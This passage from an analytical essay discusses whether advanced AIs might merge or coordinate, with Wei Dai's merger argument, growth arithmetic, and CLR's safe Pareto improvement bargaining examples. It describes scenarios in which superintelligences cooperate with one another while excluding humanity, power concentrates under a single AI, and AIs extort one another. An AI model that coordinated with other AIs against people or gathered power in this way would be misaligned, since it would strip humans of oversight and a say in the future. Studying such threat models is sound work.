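Weak might choose well and still lose if merged agents outgrow everyone else. Dai expects some countries to notice the savings and put all their productive resources under one AI, which might answer to a leader or a small group. These countries could then outcompete those that refused. His argument doesn't require AIs with explicit utility functions, because copies of one AI that serve the same person already share an aim.

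How much this matters depends on whether staying separate lowers output or slows growth. If a federation wastes 5% of what it produces but grows as fast as its merged rival, it remains 5% smaller and can probably defend itself. But if the two start out equal and the rival grows by 5% a year while the federation grows by 4%, the rival's economy will be 2.6 times the size of the federation's after a century and about 120 times its size after five centuries.

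Critics doubt that AIs will find merging so easy. Today's systems are neural networks, and whatever values they have may be tangled with everything else they have learned. An AI that read another AI's code might then learn little more about its values than a person learns about a stranger's intentions from a brain scan. Dai replies that AIs could isolate the parts of their networks that encode their values, or jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise. He adds that if some AIs can't do this, those that can will have an advantage.

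Another objection is that the ability to coordinate will probably improve gradually. People would then see power concentrating before the process was complete, and could respond. Human legal systems have also survived groups that coordinate unusually well, since even powerful groups usually lose less by using the law than by fighting.

Dai's critics could also reply that the skills that would let AIs merge, such as verifying each other's promises, would make treaties easier to make. MacAskill and Moorhouse think superintelligence could make contracts iron-clad and transaction costs very small compared with the gains from trade. If so, two AIs would give up much less by staying separate than two human companies do today. This seems to me the main weakness in the case for full merger, though such contracts help only the parties that can take part in them.

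Humans might not be able to remain a separate party by joining agreements among advanced AIs. A commenter in the online discussion *Linkpost Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk* contrasted two claims. Hanson finds it implausible that all advanced AIs would merge into a single system. Yudkowsky argues that superintelligences could exclude humans without merging, because humans can't reason reliably about the AIs' code and so can't join their agreements. He expects that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with one another but not with humanity.

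### Concentrated power and threats

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether people will reach a future that is close to the best possible, assuming that only a narrow range of futures qualifies. They think it unlikely that most people will come to share the right values. They are more hopeful that some people will, and that these people will trade with everyone else. Even so, MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at only 5–10% of what it could be.

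Concentrated power is one obstacle. If only a few people or AIs hold power, they may not hold the best values, and those with other values have nothing to offer in trade. A country that put everything under one AI, as Dai imagines, would be an extreme example.

The other main obstacle is that separate parties with power can threaten each other. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob pays her. Whether or not he pays, Bob is worse off than if Alice had never existed. On views that count bad things more heavily than good ones, using even a small fraction of resources to carry out threats could destroy most of the future's value. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if no one carries out a threat. MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that everyone would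 accept a legal system that prevented such threats, or that it would last.

Weak is easier to extort if it cares about suffering everywhere than if it cares only about its own land. Merging would end the danger once no separate party was left to threaten, but Strong could still threaten Weak while they negotiated the terms.

*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a way to make conflict less destructive without changing which side has the stronger bargaining position. In the running example, Strong and Weak could agree to fight in a way that destroys only 2 units instead of 10 if their talks fail. On its own, this agreement would cut Weak's share under the Nash solution from 5.9 units to 1.98. To prevent that, both sides would first send delegates bound to bargain as if a war would still destroy 10 units. If the delegates reach a deal, Weak still gets 5.9 units. If they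 fail, Strong expects about 97 units instead of 89.1, and Weak expects 0.98 instead of 0.9.

The Center on Long-Term Risk doesn't assume that AIs will adopt such schemes, since an AI may make an incompatible commitment before it considers them. The ability to make binding commitments can also cause conflict. If Weak irrevocably demands 5.9 of the 100 available units and Strong irrevocably demands 99, the demands total 104.9, and they will fight even though both would have preferred a deal.
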